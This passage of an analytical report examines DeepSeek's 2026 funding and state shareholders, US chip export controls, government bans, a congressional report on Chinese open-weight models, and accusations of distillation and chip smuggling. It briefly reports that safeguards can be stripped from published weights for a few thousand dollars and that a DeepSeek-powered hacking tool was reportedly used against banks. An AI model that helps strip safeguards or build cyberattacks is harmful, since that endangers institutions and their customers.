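The state then invested very little. The national AI fund's 1 billion yuan was 2% of the June round, and Liang put in 20 times as much. The 2% excludes some indirect state money, such as what Zhejiang and Shanghai state investors contributed to Monolith's fund, but no known contribution of this kind is nearly large enough to change that conclusion.

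The argument looks better after the second round, in which state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money.

| | First round | Second round | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised, billion yuan | 50 | 105.5 | 155.5 |
| From state investors, billion yuan | 1 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| State share of the money | 2% | 27% | 19% |
| State stake in DeepSeek | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

But a state-owned company does not necessarily invest on Beijing's orders. Besides the telephone companies and China Life, 杨 lists the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities. An insurer or a bank could have bought DeepSeek shares simply because it expected them to rise.

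Beijing was also supporting DeepSeek's rivals. Lazarus includes the January rounds of Moonshot ($700 million) and StepFun ($717 million) among financings for companies the government has identified as national champions. If that is right, the government had chosen several competing companies as champions.

Early access to Huawei's chips would have been more useful to DeepSeek than 1 billion yuan, but the big internet companies reportedly received larger allocations. The clearest sign that DeepSeek had a special relationship with Beijing is that, according to Mint, it had helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products better at running powerful models. The government evidently valued that work, but in June it left private investors to pay for nearly all of it.

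### The chip controls

In spring 2026 an American company needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips are advanced mainly by a score, the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. A score of 4,800 is enough to require a licence. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores

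2,000 × 8 = 16,000.

The B300 scores highest in four-bit arithmetic, with 13,500 × 4 = 54,000.

BIS has changed the rules several times. The first version, in October 2022, also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but could do AI calculations just as fast, and DeepSeek used it to train V3. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering link speed, which brought the H800 under the controls. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the component that later limited Huawei's production.

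In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for chips scoring below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. It had normally refused applications to sell these chips, but would now judge applications case by case. The B300 was still far above the limit.

These rules restricted where companies could send chips, but Chinese labs could usually still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. BIS announced an interim rule against this remote access in November 2026, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

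### Whether the controls led China to finance labs

The Next Web argued in May that China could not buy enough of Nvidia's best chips and would instead finance labs that could produce leading models without them. DeepSeek does not fit this argument well, because it almost certainly trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

The timing also gives the argument little support. Beijing set up the Big Fund eight years before the first of these controls. PitchBook's analysts, cited by Lazarus, attribute the growth in state-backed AI deals since before 2018 to a decade-long change in policy. Their figures don't show whether that growth sped up after October 2022. The national AI fund dates from January 2025, a month after the memory controls, but a 60-billion-yuan fund probably takes longer than a month to arrange.

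State investors may also have stepped in to replace private and foreign money, because total investment in Chinese AI has fallen by more than half since 2021. Kaidi Gao thinks the state favours hardware because it cannot match Nvidia. That explains the Big Fund's usual investments better than it explains a bid for a lab.

There is better evidence that the controls increased how much money DeepSeek itself needed. Huawei's chips cost about twice as much as Nvidia's for the same work, based on Liang's ratio and Epoch AI's assumed prices. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target during the second round, partly because Nvidia's high-end chips kept getting more expensive, according to 杨, who cites The Information. It also wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. Strong demand elsewhere can raise chip prices too, so the controls may not account for the whole increase.

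In late June The Next Web made the broader claim that American pressure was increasing investment across Chinese AI. It cited DeepSeek's round, a rise of 38 in the number of Chinese startups worth at least $1 billion, and a surge of investment in humanoid robots. Many of those companies have little need for the restricted chips, so the figures could equally reflect an investment boom with other causes.

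Montufar-Helu, the Beijing consultant quoted by Reuters, thought the controls gave DeepSeek a reason to spend less. They could either raise or lower its spending, because they make each unit of computing power more expensive but limit how many units DeepSeek can get. Neither effect explains why a state fund invested 1 billion yuan, and none of the reports on the fund's decision links it to the controls.

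### What state ownership adds to the risk for foreign users

A foreigner who uses DeepSeek's chatbot sends data to a company that must obey Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to give data to the police and security services on request. Both laws apply whether or not a company has state shareholders. The table compares these powers with those of the national AI fund, assuming the fund has no special rights under a private contract.

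| What the state might want | Through law and regulation | Through a 0.28% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Data about users | Can demand it for police or intelligence work | No right to it |
| Censored answers | Already requires them from public chatbots in China | Can ask, but not insist |
| DeepSeek's accounts | Tax officials can inspect them | Can read them |
| An end to open models | Could issue new rules | Liang can outvote it |

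The stake therefore adds little to the risk. A larger stake with a board seat might let officials learn of DeepSeek's plans earlier and influence them less visibly, but there is no sign that any state investor has a seat.

Foreign governments had restricted DeepSeek long before the Chinese state owned any of it. The Pentagon's IT agency started blocking the service in late January 2025. NASA, the Commerce Department and the Navy also kept it off their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia also restricted it. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

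American allies acted at about the same time. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Australia banned it from government devices that month. Italy's data protection authority had already ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

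The widest American restriction came after the round, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. DHS published the order in October 2026 but had signed it by 24 July, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). By then the Chinese registry listed the national AI fund as a shareholder, yet DHS described DeepSeek as privately owned. It cited Chinese law, servers in China, the collection of personal data and possible flaws in the software.

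Some of these concerns would apply to American models too, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out. Any chatbot run by another company receives whatever its users type. The order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

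The argument about data is much weaker for the published weights, because an organisation that runs V4 on its own machines doesn't have to send anything to China. The DHS order still covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, and the department said the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. But the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which someone running the weights doesn't need.

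China Mobile is the one link between data and ownership. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. That company was China Mobile, which invested in DeepSeek eighteen months later, so its investment cannot have caused the alleged connection.

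### The November report on open-weight models

A more serious argument is that state money lets China's leading developers charge prices that American developers struggle to match. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) made this argument in a joint report, published on 20 November 2026, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen say the Chinese developers can bear heavy losses because of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also argue that Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese open-weight models.

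The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model could be harder to remove, since a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

American companies have adopted Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

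DeepSeek's prices are poor evidence for the subsidy argument. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in April and made the cut permanent in May, before the state's money arrived, and it raised prices in August, after the round. The fund's 1 billion yuan was slightly more than DeepSeek's 2025 net loss, so it could have paid for a year of such losses, but High-Flyer had been able to cover them without help. The 28.5 billion yuan from state investors in October could support low prices for much longer if DeepSeek used it that way.

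The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China also warn that the terms are becoming less generous. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that has downloaded V4 under the MIT licence can keep using it, but would need another supplier if DeepSeek stopped publishing its successors.

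The committees' most concrete security example is an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as the Mythos preview. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report also describes break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers could misuse the weights regardless of who owned the developer.

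Uren thought the committees were vague about the risk to ordinary business users. The committees warned that standard tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any AI system, and companies should take precautions with all of them. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren thought the bigger danger was that American labs would lose the market to cheap models that were good enough.

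The chairmen announced their investigation on 29 April, a week before the press linked a state fund to DeepSeek, so the fund's bid did not prompt it. They recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models. According to Mint, Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". By then the company belonged to SpaceX, which develops its own models.

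### Accusations over copied outputs and smuggled chips

American officials and labs accuse DeepSeek of distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can be much cheaper than paying experts to write examples. The technique is common, and the dispute is over whether DeepSeek used American models in ways their owners had forbidden.

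The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the most detailed official accusation in an advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with Beijing's knowledge, and used intermediaries to avoid detection. They accused DeepSeek of using outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and called the $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the true cost of that data.

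The dates in the agencies' advisory don't fit. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the agencies' list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. These errors make the advisory harder to rely on, and it contains no request logs that an outsider could check. The accusation could still be true of GPT-4o, for example.

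In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. If those numbers are right, DeepSeek copied from Claude, but on a much smaller scale than Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but as a competitor it has an interest in the dispute.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when AP asked about the advisory for *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In the version of its R1 paper published in Nature in 2025, the company had said it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in V3's base training. It acknowledged that the web pages it used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

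China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide. It said American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to the state-run Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The cases differ in permission, because DeepSeek's licence allows distillation, while American companies' terms generally don't allow customers to train competing models. The ministry responded that the American terms were unfair. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Washington of confusing commercial competition with national security, according to the newspaper's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

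The evidence on smuggled chips is also incomplete. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation that includes the B300. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the reported scheme. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew.

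The strongest evidence is the remark about "noncompliant chips" in the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors. If the transcript is genuine, the remark came from DeepSeek's own founder. But he did not name the chips or say how DeepSeek would get them, and the remark does not show which chips trained V4. Fortune reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about the transcript.

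### How the money compares with American fundraising

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, both far more than DeepSeek's $7.4 billion. In October, *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described the imbalance as "beginning to moderate", though both American companies had by then raised more than $100 billion each.

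Whether this money narrows the gap in computing power depends on what it can buy. Liang estimated that DeepSeek had 5% of the computing power of its American competition. To raise that share, DeepSeek has to add more than 5% as much computing power as a competitor adds. The next table assumes that all three companies spend the same proportion of their money on chips. The adjusted rows halve DeepSeek's total to allow for the higher cost of Huawei's chips.

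| DeepSeek's money | Compared with OpenAI's round | Compared with Anthropic's round |
|---|---|---|
| June round, $7.4 billion | 6% | 11% |
| June round, adjusted | 3% | 6% |
| Both 2026 rounds, $23.2 billion | 19% | 36% |
| Both 2026 rounds, adjusted | 10% | 18% |

On these assumptions, the June round alone would have left DeepSeek further behind OpenAI and barely closer to Anthropic. The two rounds together would narrow the gap with both, provided DeepSeek could find enough chips and its rivals raised nothing more. State investors supplied about $4.4 billion of the total, equal to less than 4% of what OpenAI raised in March.

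A lab can also catch up by using its chips more efficiently or by copying other labs' models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that a country that distils American models can "never get ahead" of them, according to AP. That would be true of a lab that only distilled, but DeepSeek also does original work, such as V4's methods for handling long texts.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary too much to show a trend. The House Select Committee on China put China about three months behind in April 2025, and CAISI put V4 about eight months behind a year later. In November 2026 the two House committees wrote that China was no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, because Zhipu had matched the Mythos preview after five months. Five months is just under six, and the comparison covers only cybersecurity.

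DeepSeek's new funding was too recent to have much effect on any of these comparisons. The company released V4 before the June round closed, and it could not expect to get Huawei's best training chip or start training a larger model until late in the year.
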